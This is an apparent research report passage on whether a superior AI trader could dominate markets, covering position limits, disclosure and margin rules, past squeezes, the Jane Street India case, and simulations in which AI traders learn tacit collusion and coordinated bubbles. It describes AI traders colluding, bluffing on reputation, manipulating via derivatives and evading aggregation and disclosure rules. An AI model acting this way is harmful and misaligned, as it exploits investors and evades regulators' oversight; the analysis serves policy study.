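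When Situational Awareness had to sell in July 2026, Ken Griffin's firm Citadel bought most of its share portfolio, according to the Chinese-language news report *AI股神”爆仓拖累，Jane Street7月巨亏150亿，十年来首次单月亏损！* from 华尔街见闻. Some of the memory-chip and semiconductor shares most exposed to AI had fallen by about half. A private sale to one buyer gives predatory traders less opportunity than weeks of selling on an exchange, but the buyer can still demand a discount from a seller who can't wait.

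Better forecasts of an asset's value don't solve this problem. An AI could protect itself by borrowing less and holding more cash, but it would then grow more slowly.

### AI traders in models and simulations

Economists have begun to study directly how AI traders compete with people and with each other. In the model of Dou and colleagues, sophisticated humans always beat the AIs, which see only prices. The model also includes naive humans, who use their own signals correctly but ignore the information in prices. The AIs beat the naive humans only within a narrow range of conditions. Noise trading has to be low, or prices are too erratic to learn from. The naive humans' signals also have to be moderately accurate. If the signals are very accurate, the humans don't need to learn from prices, and if they are very poor, prices contain little for the AIs to learn.

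The AIs also compete with each other, since they all learn the same strategy. As their number grows, each one's profit falls towards zero.

Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, tested AI traders in a simulated market based on data for ten US shares. The traders used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. They started with no knowledge of how prices formed and saw only public information. Gufler and colleagues compared them with an ideal trader who had the same information but fully understood the market, including its own price impact.

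The AI traders learned the right general behaviour. They bought more when the public signals were better and invested a smaller share of their money in the stock when they were larger. They also made prices more accurate and the market more liquid. But they fell further behind the ideal trader as their number or combined wealth grew. Large traders did not cut back enough to allow for their price impact, and traders with many competitors took positions that were too big. Gufler and colleagues trace this to the experimental trades each AI made to learn. These trades moved prices at random, and the other AIs couldn't separate that noise from the effects of their own orders.

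By design, both studies leave out what would make a superior AI dangerous to its rivals. Dou and colleagues give only humans private signals and make every AI too small to affect prices alone. If an AI had better information than any analyst, it would play the sophisticated human's role in the model, and people who relied on prices would play the AI's. AI systems now forecast world events about as well as the best humans, so assuming that people will have the better signals no longer seems safe.

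The results on crowding depend much less on this assumption. Many AIs with the same private forecast would also compete for the same mispricings and push prices against each other. Noise from experimental trades would be a problem for any AI that learned mainly by trading in a live market, but less so for one that learned from historical data or worked out a company's value by reasoning. Neither study gives much reason to expect crowding to hold back a single AI that was far ahead of the rest.

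### Becoming the market maker

An AI could also profit from other people's need to trade. A fund pays for price impact when it buys, and the market maker that sells to it receives part of this payment. The market maker keeps the gain if the price later falls back, but loses money if the buyer knew something the market maker didn't and the price stays up.

Better forecasts help with both sides of this calculation. In the earlier example, with a share worth either $1 or $11 and 10% informed customers, ordinary market makers need a spread of $1. If an AI can recognise half of the informed customers and turn them away, it can offer a spread of 90 cents, which attracts everyone else. Out of 100 customers, it makes 45 cents on each of the 90 uninformed ones and loses $4.55 to each of the five informed ones it failed to recognise, for a total profit of about $18. Its rivals are left with only the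 five customers it rejected, who all know the true value, so they can't break even at any spread and have to leave the market. On an exchange with anonymous orders, the AI couldn't reject anyone, but it could get a similar result by changing its prices just before informed customers arrived.

Size brings a further advantage. Suppose a market maker handles 10,000 trades of $10,000 each, and customers buy or sell at random. Purchases and sales typically differ by about 100 trades, which leaves the market maker with an unwanted position of about $1 million. If it handles four times as many trades, its revenue quadruples, but the typical position only doubles. The real benefit is smaller because buy orders tend to follow other buy orders. A market maker that must unload a large position quickly also pays for price impact, as other traders do.

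Trading revenue is already concentrated in a few firms. As reported earlier, Jane Street, Hudson River Trading and Citadel Securities took in about $64 billion in 2025, or 56% of the $114 billion earned by non-bank trading firms. The two leading market makers, Jane Street and Citadel Securities, grew further in 2026. Jane Street made a record $16.1 billion in the first quarter, according to 财联社's *美量化巨头被曝，单月巨亏150亿美元* (2026). 星島日報's *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (2026) puts Citadel Securities' revenue for the first nine months at more than $15 billion, already above its 2025 total.

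These revenue shares are only a rough guide to who handles the most trades. 中财网's *Jane Street七月巨亏150亿 暴露对冲基金风险* (2026) contrasts Jane Street, which also makes long-term investments and large bets on price direction, with Citadel Securities, which focuses more on market making to control its risk.

A market maker's potential earnings depend on how much other people trade and how much they will pay to trade. If investors trade $1 trillion of US-listed shares and funds a day, and an AI stands on one side of every trade and keeps one cent per $100, it makes $100 million a day, or about $25 billion a year. That is less than Jane Street's total revenue in 2025. Once the AI had driven out its rivals, it could charge more. If it charged five times as much and half of the trading stopped, it would make about $63 billion a year. Investors could avoid a very wide spread by trading less often or by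 posting their own offers on the exchange. Glosten and Milgrom note that such offers compete with the market maker. New rivals would also have a reason to enter, although they too would mostly attract the customers that the AI didn't want.

AI market makers might not compete prices down to cost even if there were several of them. Gufler and colleagues describe an experiment by Colliard and colleagues in which simple learning algorithms acted as market makers. The algorithms learned to protect themselves against better-informed customers but did not learn to charge competitive prices, partly because random gains and losses made it hard to tell which prices worked best. (Algorithms can also learn to collude.)

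A dominant market maker could benefit its customers in some markets. Glosten and Milgrom point out that competing market makers must break even on every trade, whereas a monopolist can accept losses at one time and recover them at another. A monopolist might therefore keep trading in a share that competing firms would abandon. But investors in that share would depend on a single system and would find it very hard to trade if it stopped offering prices, as some market makers do in a crash.

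## Position limits, disclosure rules and borrowing limits

A very large trader also faces restrictions that don't depend on how its rivals behave. Governments and exchanges cap some positions, require disclosure of others, and review purchases that would give one owner control of a company. Lenders limit how much a trader can borrow. An AI could reach some of these limits well before price impact made its next trade unprofitable, but the hard caps apply to only a small part of the financial system.

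### Caps on commodity futures

A *futures contract* is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date, and a *position limit* caps how many one party may hold. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives, explains the federal limits in *Position Limits for Derivatives*. They apply to 25 contracts on physical commodities, including corn, wheat, cattle, sugar, gold, silver, copper, crude oil and natural gas.

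All 25 contracts have a limit in the *spot month*, when a contract is about to expire and sellers may have to deliver the commodity. A trader who held most of the expiring corn contracts and most of the available corn could charge almost any price to sellers who had none to deliver. The CFTC therefore sets each spot-month limit at no more than 25% of the supply it estimates sellers could deliver. The limit is 1,200 contracts (6 million bushels) for corn and 6,000 contracts (600,000 ounces) for gold.

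Outside the spot month, federal limits cover only nine agricultural contracts. The usual formula allows one trader 10% of the first 50,000 contracts outstanding and 2.5% of the rest. Under that formula, corn's limit of 57,800 contracts corresponds to about 2.2 million outstanding, so a single speculator can hold at most 2.7% of the market.

For metals and energy outside the spot month, exchanges can set either their own position limit or an *accountability level*. A trader may exceed an accountability level, but the exchange can then ask for an explanation and order the trader to stop buying or to reduce its position. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that exchanges generally have more flexibility outside the spot month than in it.

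Businesses can exceed the federal limits when they use futures to reduce their commercial risks, such as an oil refiner's exposure to crude prices. Traders who buy one contract and sell a closely related one can also exceed them. The CFTC may also let a firm exceed a limit to take over the positions of another firm that is close to default. In a crisis, an AI with plenty of cash could use this exemption to grow past the normal limit by taking over the positions of failing rivals.

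Private contracts called swaps count towards the federal limits only if their material terms are identical to those of a contract that the limits cover. *Little News is Good News* (2026), a presentation by the futures industry association FIA, describes a dispute about which swaps meet this test. Most of the industry thinks a swap that pays out in cash doesn't count if its price is based on a futures contract that requires delivery. A senior CFTC official informally took a broader view in 2022. FIA and another trade group asked the CFTC to settle the matter that December, but it never did, so each firm has to choose an interpretation.

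A trader who exceeds a limit breaks the rules, even if by accident. The fines are small for a large firm. The largest that FIA lists, from 2024, is $1.5 million, about 1% of Jane Street's average daily trading revenue in 2025. The CFTC can also ban offenders from trading, which would be a much more serious threat to an AI that relied on futures.

As FIA's title suggests, the US limits have changed little since the CFTC adopted them in 2020. Europe has moved towards narrower rules. The European Union had capped nearly all commodity derivatives, but in 2021 it restricted its limits to agricultural contracts and the most heavily used of the others. The UK regime now covers 14 critical contracts, including aluminium and tin on the London Metal Exchange (LME), according to A&O Shearman's *UK Financial Conduct Authority policy statement on reforming commodity derivatives regulatory framework* (2025).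 Since 6 July 2026, exchanges have set these limits instead of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Mayer Brown's *FAQs* (2025) describes this change as a further divergence from EU rules. Exchanges know their own markets well, but they also earn fees from the traders whose size they restrict. In *PS25/1* (2025), the FCA combines the transfer with stronger requirements for exchanges to monitor their markets.

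### Shares, currencies and government bonds

There is no general limit on how many shares, how much foreign currency or how many government bonds an investor may own. Exchanges do cap positions in options on shares, and the CFTC's *Position Limits and Position Accountability for Security Futures Products* covers futures on individual shares. The US Treasury won't sell more than 35% of a bond issue to one bidder at auction, but the bidder can buy more from other investors afterwards.

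For shares, regulators mostly rely on disclosure:

- An investor who acquires more than 5% of a US-listed company's voting shares has to say so publicly, usually within five business days. Passive investors can file a shorter form and often have more time.
- An investment manager with at least $100 million in US-listed shares has to publish its holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter.
- Anyone who trades two million US-listed shares or $20 million worth in a day has to register with the SEC as a large trader. Brokers attach the trader's identification number to its records, so the SEC can later reconstruct what it did.
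- In the EU, an investor has to tell regulators about a net short position of 0.1% of a company's shares, and the public about one of 0.5%. The SEC adopted its own rule on reporting short positions in 2023 but has postponed the first reports until 2028.

An AI building a 5% stake in a large company would probably have to reveal its purchases long before it reached that threshold. If a day's trading is about 0.1% of the company's value, as estimated earlier for large US companies, a 5% stake equals 50 days of all trading in the shares. At a participation rate of 10%, the purchase would take 500 trading days, or about two years, and several quarterly reports would show the stake as it grew. Other traders could then copy the AI or raise their prices. But an AI that bought and sold within the same quarter could make large profits without its trades appearing in these reports.

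Buying control of a company is harder. In the US, a buyer usually has to notify the competition authorities before it acquires voting shares worth more than about $130 million, and then wait 30 days while they decide whether to investigate. Purchases of up to 10% of a company's voting shares are exempt if the buyer has no plans to influence the company. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can also review foreign takeovers, and the president can block one that threatens national security.

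These reviews are the main legal obstacle to dominance, if dominance means controlling the assets. But authorities review one acquisition at a time, mainly for harm to competition or national security. An American company could use an AI's trading profits to buy 4% of every large listed company without needing approval for the portfolio as a whole, as long as it remained a passive investor.

### How lenders force a sale

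A trader who borrows has to provide *margin*, which is money or other assets that protect the lender if the trade loses money. Federal Reserve rules generally let a broker lend an investor up to half the price of shares, but large funds can get much more leverage through derivatives.

Suppose a fund has $20 million and borrows $80 million to buy $100 million of a company's shares. The lender requires the fund's own money to remain at least 15% of the position. If the shares fall by 10%, they are worth $90 million. The fund still owes $80 million, so only $10 million of its own money is left, or 11% of the position. That is enough for a position of at most $66.7 million, so the fund has to sell $23.3 million of shares.

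The sale lowers the price. If investors trade $100 million of the shares a day, σ is 3% and c is 0.84 as before, the square-root law gives a further fall of about 1.2%. The fund loses about $0.8 million on the shares it keeps and $0.2 million on the ones it sells, so it has to sell nearly $6 million more. Even if the shares later double, as the fund predicted, it will own far fewer of them.

Margin requirements are therefore likely to stop a heavily leveraged trader before any other limit does. They apply to shares and currencies as well as commodities, and lenders can often raise them at short notice. They protect others only if lenders ask for enough margin and know what else the trader owns.

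### Four very large positions

In the summer of 1979, silver cost about $9 an ounce. The Texas oil heirs Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt were buying huge amounts of silver and silver futures with several partners, and the group is often estimated to have come to hold a third of the world's silver outside government hands. No federal rule limited how many silver futures a trader could hold. On 7 January 1980, after the price had roughly quadrupled, the New York exchange COMEX announced a limit of 10 million ounces of futures per trader. Two weeks later, with silver near $50, it allowed only trades that closed existing positions. The price fell, and in late March the Hunts couldn't meet their margin calls. Silver dropped below $11 on 27 March, and banks then lent the family $1.1 billion to prevent a wider crisis.

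A jury found in 1988 that the brothers had conspired to manipulate the silver market, and in 1989 the CFTC fined each of them $10 million and banned them from trading. Today's spot-month limit of 3,000 silver contracts would stop a speculator from holding more than 15 million ounces of expiring futures that require delivery, but it would not limit purchases of silver bars.

A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2007 that the hedge fund Amaranth had held as many as 100,000 natural gas contracts for a single month, equal to about 5% of the gas the country used in a year. At times Amaranth held 40% of all outstanding contracts on the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX) for the winter of 2006–07, and as much as 75% of those for November.

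NYMEX had an accountability level of 12,000 contracts for any one month, but didn't order Amaranth to reduce its position until August 2006. Amaranth then moved much of its trading to ICE, an electronic exchange where no such limits applied. When gas prices fell in September, margin calls forced Amaranth out, and it lost about $6 billion. Congress has since brought exchanges like ICE under closer supervision. But Amaranth built much of its position in winter contracts months before they expired, and federal limits on natural gas still apply only in the spot month. In the spot month, a trader with no contracts that require delivery can hold up to 10,000 cash-settled gas contracts on each exchange, five times the normal limit.

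Archegos, the private investment firm of Bill Hwang, did something similar in shares. US prosecutors said its own capital grew from $1.5 billion to more than $35 billion in about a year, and its positions reached $160 billion with borrowing. Its exposure to the media company ViacomCBS equaled more than half of the company's freely traded shares. Archegos mostly used swaps, in which banks bought the shares and passed on the gains and losses. The banks were the legal owners, so the 5% rule and the quarterly reports didn't reveal that one investor was behind the purchases.

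Margin requirements stopped Archegos, but too late to protect its lenders. ViacomCBS shares fell in March 2021 after the company announced a sale of new stock, and within days Archegos couldn't meet its margin calls. Its banks lost more than $10 billion, including $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse. An investigation for Credit Suisse's board found that the bank had been charging average margin of only 7.5% on Archegos's swaps, so a 7.5% fall could use up that margin. Each bank also knew little about Archegos's positions at the others. In December 2021 the SEC proposed requiring investors to disclose large swap positions like these, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

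In the LME nickel crisis of March 2022, the price rose from about $29,000 a tonne on 4 March to more than $100,000 early on 8 March, as traders who had bet on falling prices by selling short rushed to buy nickel back. According to press reports, the Chinese producer Tsingshan had a short position of more than 150,000 tonnes, or around 5% of a year's world output, with only about a fifth of it on the exchange and the rest in private contracts with banks. A review by the consultants Oliver Wyman, commissioned by the LME, found that large private positions, which the exchange couldn't see, had contributed to the price spike.

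The LME stopped trading that morning and cancelled about $12 billion of trades. At the morning's prices, its members would have owed nearly $20 billion in margin, and the exchange feared that several of them would default. Margin calls usually limit a losing trader, but the exchange cancelled the trades that would have triggered them. This spared short sellers enormous losses and erased the gains of the traders on the other side. In March 2025, three years later, the FCA fined the LME £9.2 million for inadequate controls during the crisis.

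These cases are a biased sample, because traders who stop at a position limit don't cause crises. But they are useful for judging how far an AI could evade the rules. Three of the four traders held much of their position where the relevant limit or disclosure rule didn't apply, and all four positions were already huge when anyone intervened. An AI that spread its trades across exchanges, banks and private contracts could likewise build a very large position before any one exchange or bank noticed.

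### Who counts as one trader

The CFTC adds together all accounts in which the same person controls the trading or owns at least 10%. Otherwise, a company could get around a limit of 1,200 corn contracts by creating ten subsidiaries and holding 1,200 contracts in each. CME Group, the largest US futures exchange operator, uses the same test for its accountability levels, according to its *Position Limits*.

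A parent company can have a subsidiary's positions counted separately if the two trade independently. They must not know each other's trading decisions or share the employees who make them, and they must use "separately developed and independent trading systems." Two subsidiaries that relied on the same AI would probably fail the last condition, even if their staff never spoke.

How the limits apply is much less clear when the users have different owners. If 50 unrelated funds subscribe to the same AI and its supplier has authority to trade for them, the supplier controls all 50 accounts and would normally have to count their positions together. If each fund instead runs its own copy and can overrule it, each appears to be a separate trader with its own limit. Four such funds could then hold contracts for the entire deliverable supply without any of them exceeding a spot-month limit of 25%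 of that supply.

One part of the CFTC's rule requires a person who holds or controls more than one account with "substantially identical trading strategies" to combine them. It would not cover fifty owners with one such account each. The requirement is also largely unenforced. After fund managers complained that the CFTC had never defined "substantially identical", its staff said in *No-Action Relief from certain Position Aggregation Requirements under Commission Regulation 150.4* (2017) that they would not recommend enforcement unless someone used the accounts to wilfully evade the limits. Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025) reports that this relief will now last until the CFTC writes a new rule.

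The staff letter still requires traders to combine their positions if they have an "expressed or implied agreement." US law on the 5% disclosure threshold similarly treats investors who act together as a single owner. Fifty funds that knowingly used one AI to build a joint position would probably meet these tests. They would less clearly have an agreement if each copy of the AI worked out the same trade from the same news and no fund knew what the others were doing.

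The CFTC might not notice the overlap. Its staff relief also lets companies count their accounts separately without explaining why unless the CFTC or an exchange asks. PolicyRisk's *CFTC Opens Comments on Trader Paperwork Collection Plan*, a summary of a 2026 CFTC notice, indicates that companies are not submitting the reports that the rule would otherwise require. The CFTC collects daily data on large futures positions, but these data identify the people and companies behind an account, not the AI model that chose its trades.

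No regulator appears to have said whether separate owners who use the same AI should count as one trader. The CFTC held a public forum on AI trading agents on 28 October 2026. The agenda included what requirements might apply when an agent acts on a trader's behalf, but it contained no decision (EconoTimes, *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum*, 2026). The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, has promised a "grounded" approach to AI agents in finance and asked the industry for its views (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*).

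## When moving the price is itself profitable

Price impact, margin calls and position limits all restrain a trader who wants a large position at a good price. But if a trader can sell at the higher price its own buying created, or collect on a contract tied to that price, it profits from moving the price, and price impact would no longer cap its gains.

### Round trips

The simplest way to try to profit from moving the price is a *round trip*, in which a trader buys shares, which pushes up the price, and then sells them all. It usually fails because the selling pushes the price back down. In 2004, Gur Huberman and Werner Stanzl showed that if price impact is permanent, some round trips will be profitable on average unless the impact is proportional to order size.

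Suppose instead that permanent impact grows with the square root of order size, so that an order for 100 shares moves the price by one cent and an order for 900 moves it by three. Each order trades at the price after its own impact. A trader who buys 900 shares in nine equal orders raises the price by nine cents and pays an average of five cents above the starting price. Selling all 900 in one order lowers the price by only three cents, so the trader receives six cents above the starting price and makes $9. If impact were proportional to size, the sale would lower the price by nine cents and the trader would lose $45.

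This trick doesn't work in real markets, even though real impact resembles a square root. The square-root law depends on the total size of a metaorder, so nine small purchases in a row move the price about as much as one large one. The impact of each purchase also fades. Jim Gatheral showed in 2010 that if a trade's impact grows with its size raised to the power δ and fades with time raised to the power −γ, then δ + γ must be at least 1 to rule out profitable round trips. In Maitrier and colleagues' results for Tokyo, both exponents are about one half, which is just enough to meet this condition.

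Gatheral's condition is necessary but doesn't guarantee that manipulating the price is unprofitable. Gianbiagio Curato, Gatheral and Fabrizio Lillo later found trading schedules with negative expected costs in a model of this kind. Still, a trader in a real market also pays the spread when buying and when selling, and there is little evidence that a trader can easily profit from pushing a single price up and down while everyone else reacts mechanically. The better opportunities depend on other people's reactions or on a second market.

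### Followers and linked contracts

Robert Jarrow showed in 1992 that a large trader can profit if a price depends on the history of its trades as well as on what it holds now. If a rise today attracts new buyers tomorrow, the trader can sell to them at a price that its own purchases only partly created. (Jarrow's analysis also covers corners, such as the one the Hunts attempted in silver.)

Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale found in the same year that this can work even when the other investors are rational, as long as they believe a large buyer might know something. A manipulator who knows nothing can then pass for an informed trader and profit by selling before the truth comes out. Allen and Gary Gorton added that people often sell because they need cash but rarely have to buy a particular share. Purchases therefore look better informed than sales and move the price more, so a manipulator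 can push the price up by buying and then sell without pushing it all the way back down.

An AI with a long record of correct forecasts would have an unusual advantage in bluffing, because the reputation that made its honest trades more expensive would also make its bluffs more effective. Each bluff would use up some of its credibility, so the AI could not bluff often, but it would need only a few very profitable bluffs.

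A trader who holds a contract linked to a share's price can profit from moving that price without misleading anyone about the share's value. In the earlier example of a share with $1 billion of daily trading, a $250 million purchase raises the price by 0.84% and costs $1.4 million in price impact. If the price falls back and the trader then sells with the same impact, the round trip loses $2.8 million. But if the trader also holds derivatives that gain as much as $1 billion of the shares would, and these pay out while the price is high, the trader makes $8.4 million on them. The trader breaks even with derivatives equivalent to about $333 million of shares and profits with more.

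Price impact still makes the share trades lose money, but that loss doesn't grow with the derivatives position. The strategy works best when the derivative is much easier to trade than the asset that sets its value. Praveen Kumar and Duane Seppi analysed this strategy for cash-settled futures, and Jarrow showed in 1994 that adding a derivative can make manipulation possible where it wasn't before. The main economic limit is that the people on the other side of the derivatives will charge more or stop trading once they suspect manipulation, as they would with any better-informed customer.

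### Jane Street in India

The most prominent current test of this idea is a case against the trading firm Jane Street. It concerns options on Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, calculated that trading in these options on 17 January 2024 was equivalent to 353 times the trading in the underlying shares.

In its interim order of 3 July 2025, SEBI alleges that Jane Street supported the index on that January morning by buying about 43.7 billion rupees of bank shares and futures. Meanwhile, the firm built an options position more than seven times as large that would gain if the index fell. Later in the day it sold the shares and futures, and the index fell. By SEBI's calculation, the firm lost about 0.6 billion rupees on the shares and futures and made about 7.3 billion on the options.

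SEBI put the unlawful gains on all the days it singled out at 48.4 billion rupees ($503 million), about 13% of the profit it attributed to Jane Street's Indian trading between January 2023 and March 2025. SEBI barred the firm from the Indian market until the firm deposited the money. Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reports that the firm has paid but has not resumed trading in India.

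Jane Street denies manipulation. In 2025 it told staff that the trades were basic index arbitrage, in which it bought cheap shares and sold the equivalent options at a higher price. The two sides of a pure arbitrage are about equal in size, so the seven-to-one ratio doesn't fit, although a firm can run an arbitrage and make a separate bet on the same day. According to *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026), the firm has cited surveillance reports by India's National Stock Exchange to the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which is hearing its appeal, and argues that neither the exchange's inquiries nor SEBI's own had found any wrongdoing.

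The firm's lawyer added that the bank shares rose or fell regardless of what Jane Street did, and that they rose when it was selling. This doesn't rule out price impact, since random price movements often hide the effect of a large sale. For the same reason, a fall in the index after Jane Street sold doesn't prove that its sales caused the fall. Comparing price movements with the exact time and size of each trade over many days would be more informative.

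Much of the dispute is now about such records. Jane Street wants full order logs, including the names of the traders on the other side, and SEBI's communications with the stock exchange. VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026) reports that SEBI's counsel called the amount of data "absurd". SEBI says it has supplied the prices, quantities and times, and that the names don't matter because it hasn't accused the firm of colluding with anyone. On 21 October 2026 the tribunal reserved its decision on the request, and SEBI described the case as still under investigation (Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026)). Nobody has yet ruled on whether manipulation took place.

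Even if SEBI is right, the alleged gains equal only about 1.3% of the firm's revenue for 2025. But SEBI thinks the method has spread. In September 2026 it accused two related companies of using futures trades to distort the prices of smaller, less liquid shares and profit from options on them, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026). It costs less to move the price of less liquid shares, so in theory manipulators should target them.

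### AI traders that learn to hold back

These cases involve firms run by people. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether AI traders could learn to exploit their joint influence on prices without being told to. These AI traders have private information, unlike those in the group's later work on competition with humans, so they are closer to a superior forecaster.

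Kyle's example of a share that opens at $100 and is really worth $105 shows what they stand to gain. Suppose two traders know the true value, and every million shares they buy raises the price by $2.50:

| | Shares each trader buys | Average price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 667,000 | $103.33 | $1.11 million |
| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 500,000 | $102.50 | $1.25 million |
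| One holds back, one cheats | 500,000 and 750,000 | $103.13 | $0.94 million and $1.41 million |

Both do better if both hold back, but each can gain at the other's expense by buying more. Economists have long expected rivals in this position to compete unless they agree not to, or at least communicate.

The simulated market works like this in each period:

1. A new asset appears, and two AI traders learn its exact value. Each chooses one of 15 order sizes.
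2. Noise traders place a random order.
3. A market maker sees the combined order but not who placed it. It sets a price using patterns in the last 10,000 periods, aiming to limit both its pricing errors and the inventory it has to hold.
4. Other investors buy when the price is below the asset's usual value and sell when it is above. They ignore any information in the price.
5. The asset pays out, and the AI traders update their strategies.

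The AIs use *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with a score for every order size in every situation. A situation consists of the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. After each trade, the chosen order's new score is 99% of its old score plus 1% of a fresh estimate, which is the profit just earned plus 95% of the best score available in the next situation. The AIs mostly choose orders at random at first, then gradually switch to the order with the highest score.

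Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each set of conditions and waited until every trader's strategy had stayed the same for a million periods. With little noise trading, the AIs earned about 10% more than they would have by competing. In a market like the one in the table, a perfect cartel of two earns 12.5% more than competing traders would. The AIs captured about three-quarters of the possible gain, even though they could communicate only through the price.

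### Punishment and shared mistakes

When there was little noise, the AIs enforced their restraint through a *price-trigger strategy*. In the table, a price near $102.50 means both traders held back, and a price well above it suggests one of them cheated. The AIs learned to keep their orders small after a normal price and to trade aggressively after an extreme one, which made cheating unprofitable over time.

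Dou and colleagues checked this by forcing one AI trader to place a bigger order for a single period. It made more money in that period, at its rival's expense. In the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual, then drifted back to small orders. The AIs ignored tiny disturbances in the price but reacted about equally strongly to medium and large ones, as a trigger strategy requires. When the researchers removed the previous price from the AIs' memory, the extra profit disappeared.

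The AIs didn't reason about each other. While they were still choosing at random, they learned that large orders were the safer choice. Later, large orders by both traders produced extreme prices and poor profits, which lowered the score of any action that led to them. Small orders after a normal price eventually had the best score, and once both traders chose them, the resulting profits kept that score high.

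With a lot of noise trading, the AIs could no longer tell from prices who had cheated, and the forced order provoked no response. They still earned more than they would have by competing, because of a flaw in how they learned. If an AI places a large order just as noise traders happen to push the price the same way, it takes a heavy loss, gives that order a very low score and stops using it, so it never discovers that it was unlucky. A lucky order also gets a misleading score, but the AI keeps using it, and later results correct the score. Large orders have the most variable results, so the AIs wrongly abandon them. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", as opposed to the "artificial intelligence" of the trigger strategy.

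In both cases, the market became less liquid and prices less accurate. In the table, competing traders move the price two-thirds of the way to its true value, while the cartel moves it only halfway. The investors who ignored information paid for nearly all of the AIs' profit when there was little noise. When there was more, they paid about four-fifths of it and noise traders paid the rest.

The trigger strategy is more relevant than the learning flaw to a very capable AI. It became more profitable when the researchers let the AIs remember more about past prices and values. The learning flaw shrank when the AIs gave less weight to each new result, which helped them judge large orders more accurately. A trader with a better algorithm could also profit from a rival that still had the flaw. Dou and colleagues argue that traders might avoid an arms race over better algorithms. When they let the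 AIs choose how sophisticated their own learning would be, the AIs often settled on cruder versions that were more profitable for both. That arrangement seems fragile in a real market, where firms compete to build better forecasters and one newcomer could upset it.

The trigger strategy needs many investors who ignore the information in prices. Without them, the AIs must trade so cautiously to hide what they know that noise dominates the price. The strategy also weakened once there were four or more AI traders, so it would be easier to sustain with a few dominant systems than with many.

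### Building a bubble together

Holding back makes prices move too little, but the same three economists have also studied AIs that make prices move too much. Dou (2026) summarises this second paper in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*. The second paper's model gives the traders a planning module that lets them anticipate how an order today will change the market later. It also adds trend-following investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

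Here is a simplified example of what such traders could gain. News raises the value of a share from $100 to $102, and every million shares bought or sold moves the price by $1:

- Two AIs that stop at the true value buy two million shares between them, at an average of $101, and make $2 million.
- If they buy four million instead, they push the price to $104 and pay an average of $102. Trend followers see the rise and buy two million more, which takes the price to $106. The AIs then sell everything at an average of $104, and the price returns to $102. They make $8 million.

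The trend followers lose $6 million of this, because they paid an average of $105 for shares worth $102. Other traders lose the rest.

Dou's summary describes two obstacles to such a plan. Once the bubble is large, each AI gains by selling before the others. In the example, the first to sell its two million shares receives an average of $105 a share, and the second receives $103. If one AI sells so early that no large bubble forms, the others also have little means of punishing it. In simulations where trend following was strong, the AIs nevertheless learned to inflate and deflate bubbles together, without communicating, by following a more complex version of the price-trigger rule. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, regards this behaviour as potentially more damaging than the first kind, because it makes prices volatile and fragile as well as less accurate.

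The model assumes that arbitrageurs, who would normally bet against a bubble, can do so only to a limited extent. If arbitrageurs in the example could sell without limit at $102, the AIs could not push the price any higher. They would at best break even on the extra shares, so they would make no more than the $2 million they earn by stopping at the true value. Real arbitrageurs have finite capital and may run out of it before the bubble bursts. The growth of a superior AI could limit arbitrage further. If its success had already driven other funds out of research, as Grossman and Stiglitz's model suggests it might, fewer of them would know that the share was worth only $102.

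### How far to trust the simulations

Dou and colleagues describe the first study as a proof of concept. Its main experiments use two AI traders, one asset at a time and fixed rules. Real traders face many rivals with different methods, new firms can enter, and a strategy that worked last year may not work now. The simulated markets also have no regulator or exchange looking for suspicious patterns. Surveillance might catch a coordinated bubble, which involves large trades and a visible reversal. It would have more trouble detecting traders who buy less than they could, because outsiders don't know how much they would otherwise have bought.

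The AIs also learned very slowly, taking between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on their strategies. At one trade a second during US market hours, 20 million periods would take more than three years and 50 billion about 8,500. At one trade a millisecond, the range would be one trading day to eight and a half years. A firm could instead train its AI in a simulator, but the AI would then learn to cooperate with simulated rivals, and a real rival trained elsewhere might respond differently. More capable systems could also learn faster, or work out the advantages of restraint by reasoning, which a Q-learning table cannot do.

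Goldstein answers a different worry, that behaviour in a laboratory may not carry over to the real world. People sometimes act differently when they know they are in an experiment, but these algorithms cannot detect that they are in one. That is true of algorithms that use a table of scores, though perhaps not of newer systems built on language models. The experiment could still mislead, because an algorithm that behaves identically in both settings will get different results if the real market has 50 competitors instead of one.

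There is no documented case of AI traders colluding in a real financial market. Fair Observer's *How AI-Powered Collusion in Stock Trading Could Hurt Price Formation* said the same in 2023. Goldstein explains that the lack of cases is hard to interpret because researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so they couldn't easily recognise collusion if it were happening.

The closest real-world evidence comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that stations' profit margins rose after they appeared to adopt pricing software, but only where they had local competitors. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. This makes it more plausible that algorithms can soften competition outside a simulator. But petrol stations post their prices publicly and have few rivals, so they can monitor each other much more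 easily than anonymous traders on an exchange can.

### Laws that look for intent

The law on collusion and manipulation mostly depends on what people agreed to or meant to do. US antitrust law forbids agreements to fix prices, but rivals who keep prices high merely by watching one another generally don't break it. In a traditional commodity manipulation case, the CFTC has to prove that the trader intended to create an artificial price. Daniel Fischel and David Ross argued in 1991 that only intent separates a manipulative trade from an honest one, because both can involve the same orders and have the same effect on the price. In the Jane Street dispute, for example, buying bank shares in the morning could have been part of an arbitrage or an attempt to lift the index.

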